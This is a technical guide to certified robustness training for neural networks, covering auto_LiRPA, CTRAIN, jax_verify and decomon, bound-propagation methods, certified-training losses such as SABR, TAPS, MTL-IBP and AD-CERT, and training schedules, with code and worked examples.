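For a TensorFlow 2 model, it is probably better to reimplement the parts of PaRoT that the model needs. TensorFlow 2 can still record a model as a graph with `tf.function`, and the graph algorithm is only about 25 lines long. Most of the work is writing a rule for each type of operation. Building the graph from the model's Python code helps, because a model loaded from TensorFlow's SavedModel format may hide many operations inside a single function call. The optimizer code also has to change, and TensorFlow lists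 a Keras equivalent for each old optimizer.

The toy network is a good first test for the new code. At (0.5, 0.4) with ε = 0.1, the bounds on its margin should be [−0.1, 0.6] for boxes and [0.05, 0.525] for hybrid zonotopes. Narrower bounds from the same rules would mean the code has an error and might certify inputs that aren't safe.

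## Wrapping an existing PyTorch, JAX or Keras model

auto_LiRPA does for PyTorch what PaRoT does for TensorFlow: it reads an existing model's graph and works out guaranteed bounds on its output. The letters after "auto" stand for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis. Xu and colleagues released it in 2020, and unlike PaRoT it is still in wide use. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe it as the most widely used implementation of α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that searches for the best slope of each ReLU's lower line instead of choosing it by a fixed rule.

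### From the model to a graph of rules

The user passes the model and a dummy input of the right shape to a class called `BoundedModule`. The library traces the model on this input, recording each operation. It then reads the recorded graph through ONNX, a standard format for neural networks, and looks up a bounding rule for every operation.

A trace records only the operations that ran, so if the model's code has a Python `if` that depends on the input's values, the graph will contain only the branch that the dummy input took. The bounds are then valid only for that branch, and there may be no error message. Comparing the wrapped model's scores with the original's on a few hundred real inputs is a quick way to catch this.

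Xu and colleagues list rules for affine layers, activations, and functions of two values, such as multiplication. The last rule bounds the function with one plane above it and one below.

The planes for a product follow from a short argument. Let x lie between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y can be negative, so their product can't be either, and multiplying it out gives

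$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y$$

The same argument with x − l_x and u_y − y gives

$$xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y$$

With this rule, auto_LiRPA can handle the attention layers of Transformers, which PaRoT can't.

### Going backwards through branches

With a rule for every operation, auto_LiRPA can calculate CROWN's bounds on the whole graph. It uses a count to make sure that it has added up the coefficients from every branch before it picks a line for a value:

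1. For each value, count the operations that use it and that lead to the output.
2. Give the output a coefficient of 1 and put it in a queue.
3. Take a value from the queue and replace it with a linear function of the values it was computed from. Add the new coefficients to those values, add any constant to a running total, and lower each value's count by one.
4. When a value's count reaches zero, put it in the queue.
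5. When only the model's inputs have coefficients left, minimize or maximize the linear function over the perturbation set.

The count in step 1 leaves out operations that don't lead to the output, such as a second output head. The backward pass never reaches them, so a value waiting for them would wait forever.

Suppose a = ReLU(z) with z between −1 and 1, and a model computes 3a in one branch and 2a in another, then subtracts the second from the first. The result is a, which lies between 0 and 1. If the algorithm combines the coefficients from both branches before bounding a, the coefficient is 3 − 2 = 1, and a lower line of slope zero gives the exact lower limit, 0. If it bounds a separately for each branch, it subtracts an upper limit of 2 from a lower limit of 0 and gets −2, which is loose but sound. A faulty implementation that kept only the second branch's coefficient, −2, would get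 an upper limit of 0, which is wrong because the result can reach 1.

By definition, a reverse topological order places every operation after all the operations that use its output, so someone writing their own version can use either this order or the count. LeCates and Wu, whose C++ tool Luna uses the same kind of count, disagree. They write that a plain reverse topological order doesn't guarantee correct results where branches meet.

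LeCates and Wu also note that current tools, Luna included, guarantee their bounds only up to floating-point rounding.

### What the user writes

The following code follows the pattern in auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start*, with a matrix and a loss added for training a classifier:

```python
from auto_LiRPA import BoundedModule, BoundedTensor, PerturbationLpNorm

wrapped = BoundedModule(model, torch.zeros_like(x[:1]))

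# for each batch x with labels y:
ball = PerturbationLpNorm(norm=float("inf"), eps=eps)
x_set = BoundedTensor(x, ball)

I = torch.eye(num_classes, device=x.device)
C = I[y].unsqueeze(1) - I
lower, _ = wrapped.compute_bounds(
    x=(x_set,), C=C, method="CROWN-IBP", bound_upper=False)

loss = F.cross_entropy(-lower, y)
loss.backward()
```

`BoundedTensor` marks x as perturbed. The matrix `C` turns scores into margins, which the library then bounds. Its row for class j computes the correct class's score minus the score of j. The row for the correct class is all zeros, so that margin is 0 and the cross-entropy in the last lines equals the worst-case formula, ln(1 + Σe^(−m_j)).

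The bounds are differentiable, so `backward()` computes gradients for the weights as usual. The safest approach is to build the optimizer from `wrapped.parameters()` and, after training, to check that the original and wrapped models give the same scores before saving the original. If the data pipeline normalises the images, ε needs the same scaling as in an attack.

auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* lists the options for `method`. They include "IBP", "CROWN-IBP" (the hybrid), "CROWN" and "CROWN-Optimized", which is α-CROWN and takes repeated passes. The first two are the usual choices for training and the others are for checking. On the toy network, which needs no `C` because it outputs a margin directly, "IBP" should return [−0.1, 0.6] and "CROWN" [0.05, 0.5].

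Perturbation sets are also classes. The library includes balls in the usual norms, a set that limits how many coordinates change, and word substitution. To add another, the user writes a class with two methods. `init` sets up the starting bounds, and `concretize` finds the minimum or maximum of a linear function over the set.

For a uniform change in brightness of up to ε, a linear function with coefficients A has the minimum

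$$A \cdot x - \varepsilon\,\Big|\sum_i A_i\Big|$$

because every coordinate moves by the same amount. With this formula, CROWN finds the true lower limit of the toy network's margin under brightness changes, as the hybrid zonotope does. This works only if the inner layers also get linear bounds. With "CROWN-IBP", the inner boxes would again treat the two inputs as independent.

The perturbed tensors can also be the model's weights. Xu and colleagues used this to train small classifiers whose loss provably stays low when the weights move a short distance. On small subsets of MNIST and FashionMNIST (images of clothing), these classifiers tended to do better on test data than ordinarily trained ones, especially with large batches. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement might be a side effect of the training objective. The auto_LiRPA documentation has a script that runs this kind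 of training with CROWN-IBP.

### Supported operations and how to add one

The library lists its supported operations in the source file `bound_op_map.py`. Xu and colleagues used it to train DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt image classifiers, a convolutional network with batch normalisation, an LSTM and a Transformer. According to the copy of the project's README in Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA*, the developers added optimized bounds for sigmoid, tanh and max pooling in 2021 and for sine, cosine and GELU (the activation in many Transformers) in 2023. The library can therefore handle most of the models that PaRoT rules out, including ResNets.

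When auto_LiRPA can't parse a model, it should fail as soon as the user tries to wrap it, before any training, which is much better than silently producing a wrong bound. Lightrun's *BatchNorm2d support* reproduces a bug report from a user who added a batch normalisation layer to one of the training examples and got an error on the line that creates the `BoundedModule`. Since Xu and colleagues trained a network with such layers, the cause may have been a version mismatch rather than a missing rule.

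auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* explains how to add an operation without changing the library:

1. Put the computation in a PyTorch `Function` and give it a `symbolic` method, which sets the name that appears in the ONNX graph.
2. Call that `Function` from the model.
3. Write a class with the bounding rules.
4. Pass a dictionary from the name to the class as `custom_ops` when creating the `BoundedModule`.

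Step 2 may mean editing a line of the model's code, but the function it computes stays the same.

The class needs a rule only for the methods the user plans to run: `interval_propagate` for IBP, `bound_backward` for CROWN and `bound_forward` for forward mode. CROWN-IBP needs the first two. If the operation is monotonic, the first takes one line:

```python
class BoundMyActivation(Bound):
    def __init__(self, attr=None, inputs=None, output_index=0, options=None):
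        super().__init__(attr, inputs, output_index, options)
        self.use_default_ibp = True

    def forward(self, x):
        return my_activation(x)
```

The default rule applies the function to both ends of the interval, which isn't sound if the function has a minimum or maximum between them. For example, SiLU, which is x times the sigmoid of x, is about −0.14 at −3 and 0 at 0, but falls to about −0.28 near −1.28. The default rule would miss that minimum and could certify unsafe inputs. For a function that decreases everywhere, the order of the two limits needs checking because they may come out reversed.

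According to auto_LiRPA's *Installation*, the library needs Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.0 or later, and users install it from the source code on GitHub. The auto_LiRPA package on PyPI is the old version 0.2, so `pip install auto_LiRPA` is likely to install outdated code. The newest entry in the README is from December 2025. Because the source changes between releases, it makes sense to record which commit a project uses.

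### Loss fusion

The code above runs the backward calculation with one row for each class. Loss fusion, which makes the loss the output of the graph, needs only one row.

The cross-entropy is the logarithm of a sum:

$$L = \ln S, \qquad S = \sum_j e^{-m_j}$$

where the correct class's own margin is 0 and contributes 1. Without fusion, the library finds a lower limit for each m_j and puts them all into the formula. With fusion, it places a straight line above each exponential and carries the weighted sum of the margins backwards as a single row. Since the logarithm always increases, the logarithm of an upper limit on S is an upper limit on the loss. (Xu and colleagues' theorem calls this quantity a lower bound of S, which must be a slip, as the argument needs an upper one.)

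Fusion can also make the bound tighter. Take three classes whose two margins are 1 + t and 1 − t, where t can be anything from −1 to 1. Each margin can fall to 0, but not both at once. Without fusion, the formula uses 0 for both, and the loss is ln 3 = 1.099. With fusion, each exponential gets the chord over the interval from 0 to 2:

$$e^{-m} \le 1 - 0.432m$$

Adding the two chords cancels t because the margins always sum to 2. So S ≤ 3 − 0.432 × 2 ≈ 2.135, and the loss is at most 0.759, which is the true worst case.

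Xu and colleagues prove that fusion is at least as tight when both versions start from the same limits on the margins, but in training they usually start from different ones. The chords need an interval for each margin, and with fusion those intervals come from IBP. For the toy network, IBP puts the margin between −0.1 and 0.6, which raises the chord. Fusion then saves computation but is slightly less precise, with a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.668 for the hybrid without fusion and 0.744 for IBP alone.

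Fusion cut the time per epoch for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 by about 40%, and the savings on larger networks were bigger. These are some of Xu and colleagues' other measurements, in seconds per epoch, on the same four GTX 1080 Ti cards:

| Network and data | Ordinary | IBP | IBP+Backward | IBP+Backward with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 14.8 | 32.4 | 132.7 | 55.8 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.1 | 54.4 | out of memory | 90.8 |
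| CNN-7, Tiny ImageNet | 56.7 | 112.1 | out of memory | 163.3 |
| WideResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 133.1 | 407.7 | out of memory | 635.5 |

The four cards have 44 GB in total, and WideResNet used 39 GB even with fusion. Newer cards have more memory, so some of the failures wouldn't recur today, but 100 epochs of the setup in the last row would also have taken nearly 18 hours on the hardware of the time.

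### Synonyms instead of pixels

Xu and colleagues also used bounds to train their LSTM and Transformer classifiers, which judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. An attacker may replace up to six words, each with a synonym from a fixed list. The perturbed tensor is the sequence of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network, because words aren't numbers and can't be bounded directly.

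The table gives clean accuracy and the share of test sentences certified against one replacement and against six. For the ordinarily trained networks, it uses whichever bounds certified the most sentences. The other rows are averages over five training runs that allowed six replacements.

| Network | Training | Clean | One word | Six words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | ordinary | 84.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
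| LSTM | IBP | 79.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| LSTM | IBP+Backward | 79.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Transformer | ordinary | 82.0% | 65.0% | 38.7% |
| Transformer | IBP | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Transformer | IBP+Backward | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

Training on bounds lowered the Transformer's clean accuracy by about 3.5 points and doubled the share of sentences certified against six replacements. It lowered the LSTM's clean accuracy by about five points.

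The tighter bounds made little difference. The LSTM's gain of 0.4 points is much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 1.5 points. The Transformer's gain of 0.8 points is more likely to be real, since its runs varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. For a text model with short sentences, it is reasonable to start with IBP and move to the hybrid only if the results fall short.

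IBP certifies exactly as many sentences against six replacements as against one. This is probably because the box around each word's embedding has to contain all its synonyms, and boxes can't represent how many words have changed. IBP therefore bounds the case where every word changes, whatever the limit on replacements. Linear bounds can take the limit into account in the last step by picking the replacements that lower the margin most, so they certify fewer sentences for the ordinary Transformer as the limit rises.

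The guarantee covers only the listed synonyms. Typing errors, added words and changes in word order are outside the perturbation set, and the network may fail on any of them.

### Ready-made training loops

auto_LiRPA computes bounds but leaves the training schedule to the user, apart from its example scripts. RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN* fills that gap. It is a PyTorch library built on auto_LiRPA, and its main developer is Konstantin Kaulen, whose work on comparing certified training methods has already come up. It has nine training methods: IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS, MTL-IBP, CC-IBP, Exp-IBP and CC-Dist. Most of the newer ones combine bounds with an attack.

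Each method has its own wrapper, and they all work in the same way:

```python
from CTRAIN.model_wrappers import ShiIBPModelWrapper

wrapped = ShiIBPModelWrapper(
    model=model, input_shape=[3, 32, 32], eps=2/255, num_epochs=160)
wrapped.train_model(train_loader)
clean, certified, attacked = wrapped.evaluate(test_loader)
```

Here `model` can be the user's own PyTorch module if auto_LiRPA supports its operations. But the examples use CTRAIN's built-in networks and data loaders, and anyone replacing them should check two things.

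Normalising the inputs changes the scale of ε. In CTRAIN's worked example on MNIST, the loader normalises the pixels from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −0.42 to 2.82, so an ε of 0.1 becomes about 0.32. A user's own loader has to match whatever conversion the wrapper uses.

This wrapper may also reset the starting weights. It uses IBP with improvements by Shi and colleagues, whose recipe includes a special initialisation. That helps a new network but would erase what a trained one has learned. A short run with the learning rate at zero will show whether this happens, because the weights will change only if the wrapper resets them.

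CTRAIN can also search for good settings. It trains a network with many combinations of settings and returns those that no other combination beats on both clean and certified accuracy. The documentation's example runs 100 trials of 160 epochs, or up to 16,000 epochs. At the speed that Xu and colleagues measured for IBP on CNN-7, this would take about four days, and the method in the example probably needs more time per epoch than IBP. RWTH Aachen University also publishes networks from its own searches on CIFAR-10, so users with a standard task can see the possible trade-offs before training.

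CTRAIN 1.0.0 was released in October 2026 under an MIT licence. Complete verification needs extra packages, which a separate command, `ctrain-install-git-deps`, installs. Of the libraries here, CTRAIN is the easiest to start with for a PyTorch image classifier. For other kinds of output, it has an experimental option that trains on properties such as "this output is always larger than that one".

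CTBench, from ETH Zurich, was built to compare many of the same methods, including IBP, SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP, under uniform, carefully tuned conditions. It is therefore more useful as a source of settings and baselines than as a wrapper for someone else's model.

### JAX and Keras

For JAX, Google DeepMind's jax_verify works directly on a model's function. JAX can record any function as a list of basic operations, and jax_verify applies a bounding rule to each one. The user fixes the weights inside a function of the input, gives lower and upper limits for the perturbation set, and calls `interval_bound_propagation` or one of the CROWN variants. The bounds are ordinary JAX arrays, so `jax.grad` can differentiate them.

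Because jax_verify depends on how JAX represents operations internally, a new version of JAX can break it. It's worth running its examples against the installed version first. If they fail and the network has only dense layers and ReLUs, IBP is short enough to write by hand:

```python
def ibp(params, lo, hi):
    for i, (W, b) in enumerate(params):
        c, r = (lo + hi) / 2, (hi - lo) / 2
        c, r = c @ W + b, r @ jnp.abs(W)
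        lo, hi = c - r, c + r
        if i < len(params) - 1:
            lo, hi = jax.nn.relu(lo), jax.nn.relu(hi)
    return lo, hi
```

On the toy network this returns [−0.1, 0.6]. A convolution works the same way, applying the filter to the centre and the filter's absolute value to the radius.

Airbus develops decomon, a library that converts a Keras model layer by layer into a second Keras model that outputs bounds, using IBP, forward linear bounds or CROWN. A user can put these bounds into a training loss. Because decomon converts layers rather than basic operations, a custom layer needs its own conversion even if it only combines operations that decomon already handles in other layers. Users also need to know whether their installed version of decomon supports Keras 2 or Keras 3 before converting a model.

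The table compares these tools with PaRoT.

| Tool | Framework | Models it accepts | Bounds | Training support | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaRoT | TensorFlow 1 | saved or running graphs, about 30 operations | IBP, hybrid zonotope | bounds for the user's own loss | source code only |
| auto_LiRPA | PyTorch | most standard modules, including Transformers | IBP, forward, CROWN, α-CROWN | differentiable bounds, loss fusion, example scripts | source code, README updated December 2025 |
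| CTRAIN | PyTorch | modules that auto_LiRPA supports | IBP and CROWN variants | nine complete training methods | 1.0.0, October 2026 |
| CTBench | PyTorch | mainly standard image classifiers | mainly IBP | complete training methods for comparison | source code |
| jax_verify | JAX | functions made of supported operations | IBP, CROWN variants | differentiable bounds | source code |
| decomon | Keras | models made of supported layers | IBP, forward, CROWN | bounds as a Keras model | PyPI package |

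## Choosing the loss and schedule for certified training

Training on computed bounds requires choosing what loss to build from them and how quickly to raise ε during training, and these choices make a large difference. Kaulen and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on IBP bounds for ε = 8/255 with many settings. The results ranged from 62.20% clean and 28.33% certified accuracy to 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy.

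### Why training on boxes lowers clean accuracy

Plain IBP training computes the cross-entropy loss from the box's lower bounds on the margins. For the toy network at (0.5, 0.4) with ε = 0.1, this loss is 0.744, while the true worst-case loss is 0.644. An optimizer can reduce the box loss by raising the margins or by narrowing the boxes, but narrowing the boxes can make the network worse.

To see how, multiply x₁ by an adjustable weight s in both hidden units:

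$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s\,x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s\,x_1 - x_2)$$

The original network has s = 1. At the attacked input, (0.5, 0.3), both ReLUs are on and s cancels out of the margin, so a loss on attacked inputs has no gradient with respect to s. The box's lower limit is 0.1 − 0.2s as long as s is at least 0.5. Training s alone on the box loss would therefore lower it to 0.5, with these results:

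| | s = 1 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean margin | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| True lowest margin | 0.1 | 0 |
| Box's lower limit | −0.1 | 0 |

The box is now exact, but the clean margin has halved and the true worst case is also worse. The second hidden unit is zero for every input in the perturbation set, so the network no longer uses half of its hidden layer there.

Larger networks also lose active neurons under IBP training. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reports that an unperturbed MNIST digit activates 43% of neurons after ordinary training. At ε = 0.1, the newer methods TAPS and MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than IBP did but reached better clean and certified accuracy, so a low share of active neurons is not always a problem.

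### Losses between the attack and the box

The oldest way to weaken the pressure towards narrow boxes is to mix in the clean loss with a weight κ:

$$\kappa\,L(f_\theta(x), y) + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

With κ = 0.5, the toy network's loss is 0.649. In the original recipe, κ falls from 1 to 0 while ε grows.

CROWN-IBP uses boxes for the inner layers and linear bounds for the output, which lowers the toy network's loss to 0.668. A second weight, β, can move training from these tighter bounds to plain boxes:

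$$L_{\mathrm{ver}} = \beta\,L_{\mathrm{CROWN\text{-}IBP}} + (1-\beta)\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

The original schedule starts at β = 1, where the tighter bounds stabilise early training, and ends at β = 0. The training loss can still include the clean loss, with its own weight κ.

SABR uses a box, but a smaller one. A ratio τ between 0 and 1 sets the size:

1. Run a PGD attack that may change each coordinate by at most (1 − τ)ε.
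2. Put a box of radius τε around the attacked input. This box always fits inside the perturbation set.
3. Pass the small box through the network with IBP and compute the loss from its bounds.

With τ = 0.5, the attack on the toy network moves x₂ from 0.4 to 0.35. The small box then covers x₁ from 0.45 to 0.55 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.4. So h₁ is at least 0.75 and h₂ is at most 0.25, which gives a lower bound of 0 on the margin and a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. For small radii, SABR also shrinks the boxes by a constant factor at each ReLU.

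MTL-IBP runs the attack and IBP separately on the full perturbation set and mixes the two losses:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(f_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv}}), y) + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

With α = 0.5, the toy network's loss is 0.694. Two closely related methods both give 0.693 here. CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP takes a weighted geometric mean of the two losses.

TAPS (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023, *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*) instead splits the network in two. It passes a box through the first part with IBP, then runs PGD inside the resulting box to find the worst values for the second part. The two methods' errors partly cancel, because the box includes values that can't occur, which raises the estimated worst-case loss, while PGD may miss the worst values, which lowers it.

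The toy network is too shallow for TAPS to help. A box around h₁ and h₂ doesn't preserve the relation between them, so an attack inside that box still finds a margin of −0.1. But suppose the second part of a network takes a value *a* between 0 and 1 and computes ReLU(2*a*) − ReLU(*a*). IBP gives a lower bound of −1, while an attack that searches over *a* finds the true minimum, 0.

Training both parts together requires a gradient from the attacked point back to the limits of the box, which Mao and colleagues define by hand. When the point is at the lower limit, that limit receives the whole gradient, and its share falls to zero as the point moves halfway across the box. The same rule applies to the upper limit. They also run a separate attack for each wrong class and multiply the TAPS loss by the IBP loss, which keeps the network easy to certify. The STAPS variant starts from SABR's small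 box.

These are the losses on the toy network:

| Loss | Lowest margin it uses | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| PGD attack | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 0.05 | 0.668 |
| SABR, τ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.694 |
| IBP, κ = 0 | −0.1 | 0.744 |

The losses put more pressure on the network to be easy to bound as they move from the attack to IBP. In SABR, the lower limit is 0.1 − 0.2τs when the weight s is close to 1, so τ scales the pressure on s from none at τ = 0 to the full IBP pressure at τ = 1. In MTL-IBP, α has the same effect because only the box term depends on s. Raising τ or α makes the network's robustness easier to prove but leaves it less freedom to fit the data.

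SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP don't guarantee an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, although all three are above it in this example. This doesn't weaken the final certificate, because a verifier produces the proof by checking the finished network. During training, a closer estimate can be more useful than a guaranteed bound. On a small MNIST network, SABR's mean error in estimating the worst-case loss was about one sixth of IBP's, and TAPS reduced the error by another factor of five.

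The methods also differ in how much computation they need. With M attack steps, SABR and MTL-IBP take about M + 2 times as long as ordinary training. TAPS runs an attack for every class. If the attacked part is a tenth of the network and M is 8, TAPS takes about 11 times as long as ordinary training when there are ten classes, and about 180 times as long when there are 200.

The attack used in training can be weak. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, training with TAPS gave a certified accuracy of 93.36% with a single attack step and 93.62% with 20. This is probably because networks trained on bounds have smoother losses near each input, which makes adversarial inputs easier to find.

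### Adversarial distillation

In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to match the output of one that has already finished training (the teacher). Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use it to replace the attack loss in MTL-IBP. Their method, AD-CERT, has the loss

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\mathrm{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{student}}(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

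where P is a network's class probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The teacher has the same architecture as the student and has already had PGD training. Its weights stay fixed. It sees the original image, while the student sees an image attacked to fool the student. Only the student's bounds enter the IBP term.

The teacher's probabilities work as soft labels, so the gradient of the distillation term with respect to a class score is the student's probability for that class minus the teacher's. Suppose the student is the toy network, which gives the correct class 52.5% on the attacked input, and the teacher gives that class 90% on the original input. The gradient for the correct class's score is then −0.375, and it reaches zero when the student's margin is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. With an ordinary label, the gradient is −0.475 and never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing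 the margin up. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the objective smoother, but their experiments measure accuracy and don't test this explanation directly.

The gains are small. The table compares AD-CERT's certified accuracy with the MTL-IBP results in Mao and colleagues' benchmark:

| Data and radius | MTL-IBP | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.41% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.41% | 35.84% |
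| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 27.73% | 28.19% |

Changing the random seed can change accuracy by a similar amount. Kaulen and colleagues saw standard deviations of up to 0.5 points and treat smaller differences as insignificant. They also got 30.67% on Tiny ImageNet by tuning MTL-IBP, a larger gain than AD-CERT's. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, AD-CERT had a higher average and varied less. It averaged 35.78% over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.15, while MTL-IBP averaged 35.05% with a standard deviation of 0.90.

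Melis and colleagues report a much larger gain, of up to 5.4 points, over CC-DIST, which distils a teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities. But that largest gain was on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where their run of CC-DIST reached only 59.80% certified accuracy, compared with the 64.60% its developer had reported. Most of the gain may therefore come from differences in the teacher or the tuning.

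The student must be trained on attacked images. In a test at 8/255 without the IBP term, a student trained to match a robust teacher only on clean images had 0.52% accuracy under attack, compared with the teacher's 42.48%.

The teacher's own robustness seems to matter less. With an ordinarily trained teacher, AD-CERT reached 35.37% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about half a percentage point less than with a robust one. Someone who already has an accurate network could therefore use it as the teacher for a new copy of the same architecture. The 35.37% comes from a single run, however, so it's worth comparing the result with plain MTL-IBP.

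### Why tighter bounds can train worse

The tightest bounds that are computationally feasible often don't give the best training loss. Mao and colleagues write in the TAPS paper that more precise bounds give strictly worse results, but the later benchmark is mixed. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP certified 35.28% and the tighter CROWN-IBP only 32.59%. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP did better, with 57.11% against 55.99%, and it was also ahead on Tiny ImageNet. For CROWN-IBP, at least, tighter bounds seem to hurt mainly at large radii.

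Mao and colleagues cite two explanations for the poor results. Lee and colleagues (2021) attributed them to losses that aren't smooth, and Jovanović and colleagues (2022) to losses that are discontinuous or too sensitive to the weights.

CROWN's rule for choosing a ReLU's lower line can make the loss jump. Suppose the margin is h + 0.5, where h is the output of a ReLU whose input ranges from −1 to u. If u = 1.01, the rule gives the lower line a slope of 1, so the lower limit of h is −1 and the logistic loss is 0.974. If u = 0.99, the slope is 0, so the lower limit is 0 and the loss is 0.474. A tiny change in the weights can therefore roughly halve the loss, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump. The box's lower limit is 0 in both cases, so its loss does not jump here.

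Even without a jump, a tighter bound can have a less useful gradient. In the original toy network, give x₂ an adjustable weight w in the second hidden unit, so that h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − wx₂). For w between 0.8 and 2, the two lower limits are

$$\text{box: } 0.3w - 0.4 \qquad\qquad \text{CROWN: } 0.2 - \frac{0.3\,w(2-w)}{1+w}$$

The box bound is linear in w, whereas the CROWN bound is a ratio of polynomials in w, because w also changes the slope of the line that bounds the ReLU from above.

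| w | True lowest margin | Box | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Raising w from 0.8 to 1.2 increases the true lowest margin by 0.12. The box lower bound is always too low, but it also rises by 0.12. CROWN's lower bound is closer to the true margin but rises by only 0.03, so its gradient greatly understates the benefit of raising w. One weight in a toy network doesn't explain how a large network behaves, but the example shows that a tighter bound can have a less accurate gradient.

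IBP training also makes the network's boxes nearly exact, as it did with s = 0.5, so a box's initial looseness matters less than it seems. Melis and colleagues cite evidence that training on other kinds of bounds doesn't have this effect.

Giving every lower line a slope of 0 removes the jump described above, though it loosens some bounds. Another remedy is to move β towards 0, so that the tighter bounds are used only at the start of training. Balauca and colleagues (2024) smooth the loss with Gaussian noise, which averages it over small changes to the weights and turns a jump into a slope that an optimizer can follow. Mao and colleagues still consider boxes the most effective bounds for training. The most successful approach so far, used by SABR and MTL-IBP, is to keep the box but reduce its influence.

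### The training schedule

If training starts at the full ε, the boxes are so wide that the loss gives little useful guidance. The usual schedule therefore starts at ε = 0, where each box is a single point and the box loss equals the clean loss. The toy network's box limit is 0.3 − 4ε, which is positive until ε reaches 0.075.

For a new network, the current recipe is:

1. **Initialise the weights for narrow boxes.** In a layer with n inputs and no batch normalisation, weights with a standard deviation of about 2.5/n keep the average box radius constant from layer to layer. For n = 100 this is 0.025, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary initialisation.
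2. **Warm up on the clean loss.** This takes between zero and five epochs.
3. **Ramp up ε.** Raise it exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp, then linearly. Change κ and β over the same period.
4. **Regularise during the ramp.** Shi and colleagues' regulariser penalizes boxes that grow from layer to layer and an imbalance between active and inactive ReLUs. Its weight falls to zero as ε reaches its final value.
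5. **Train at the full radius.** Lower the learning rate twice during this phase.

Mao and colleagues call the ramp "warm-up", which can cause confusion. AD-CERT's schedule for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is typical, with one clean epoch and an 80-epoch ramp out of 160 epochs in total. It uses Adam with an initial learning rate of 0.0005, which is multiplied by 0.2 at epochs 120 and 140. For 8/255, the ramp takes 120 of 240 epochs.

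The final training radius can be larger than the one the user wants to certify. Kaulen and colleagues tried training radii from 1 to 2 times the certification radius. Their best certified IBP result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 came from training at 1.467 times that radius. For MTL-IBP, the attack can also have its own, larger radius, which puts more emphasis on the attack loss.

With auto_LiRPA and the `pgd` function shown earlier, an MTL-IBP loop for an existing model looks like this:

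```python
I = torch.eye(num_classes, device=device)
for step, (x, y) in enumerate(batches):
    eps = eps_train * min(max(step - warm, 0) / ramp, 1.0)

    x_adv = pgd(wrapped, x, y, eps, eps / 4, steps=8)
    attack_loss = F.cross_entropy(wrapped(x_adv), y)

    ball = PerturbationLpNorm(norm=float("inf"), eps=eps)
    lower, _ = wrapped.compute_bounds(
        x=(BoundedTensor(x, ball),), C=I[y].unsqueeze(1) - I,
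        method="IBP", bound_upper=False)
    box_loss = F.cross_entropy(-lower, y)

    loss = (1 - alpha) * attack_loss + alpha * box_loss
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()
    torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_(wrapped.parameters(), 10)
    optimizer.step()
```

`warm` and `ramp` count batches, and `batches` iterates over the data for the chosen number of epochs. The ramp is linear for simplicity. While ε is zero, both losses equal the clean loss, so the warm-up needs no separate code. To train using IBP with κ, the user can replace `x_adv` with `x` and use κ = 1 − α.

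### Which settings matter most

Kaulen and colleagues searched over all these settings at once, with 300 training runs for each method on each benchmark. They then estimated how much of the variation in accuracy each setting explained. The weights κ, τ and α were important on every benchmark, and the training and attack radii often were too.

The table shows the values at the two ends of each method's trade-off. The final κ is defined as the starting κ multiplied by a factor. The source's listing apparently gives this factor as the "end" value, since some "end" values are higher than the starting ones, so the κ column here shows the product.

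| Data and radius | Setting with the highest | IBP, final κ | CROWN-IBP, final β | SABR, τ | MTL-IBP, α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | clean accuracy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| | certified accuracy | 0.18 | 1 | 0.029 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | clean accuracy | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.305 | 0.216 |
| | certified accuracy | 0.46 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.488 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | clean accuracy | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
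| | certified accuracy | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

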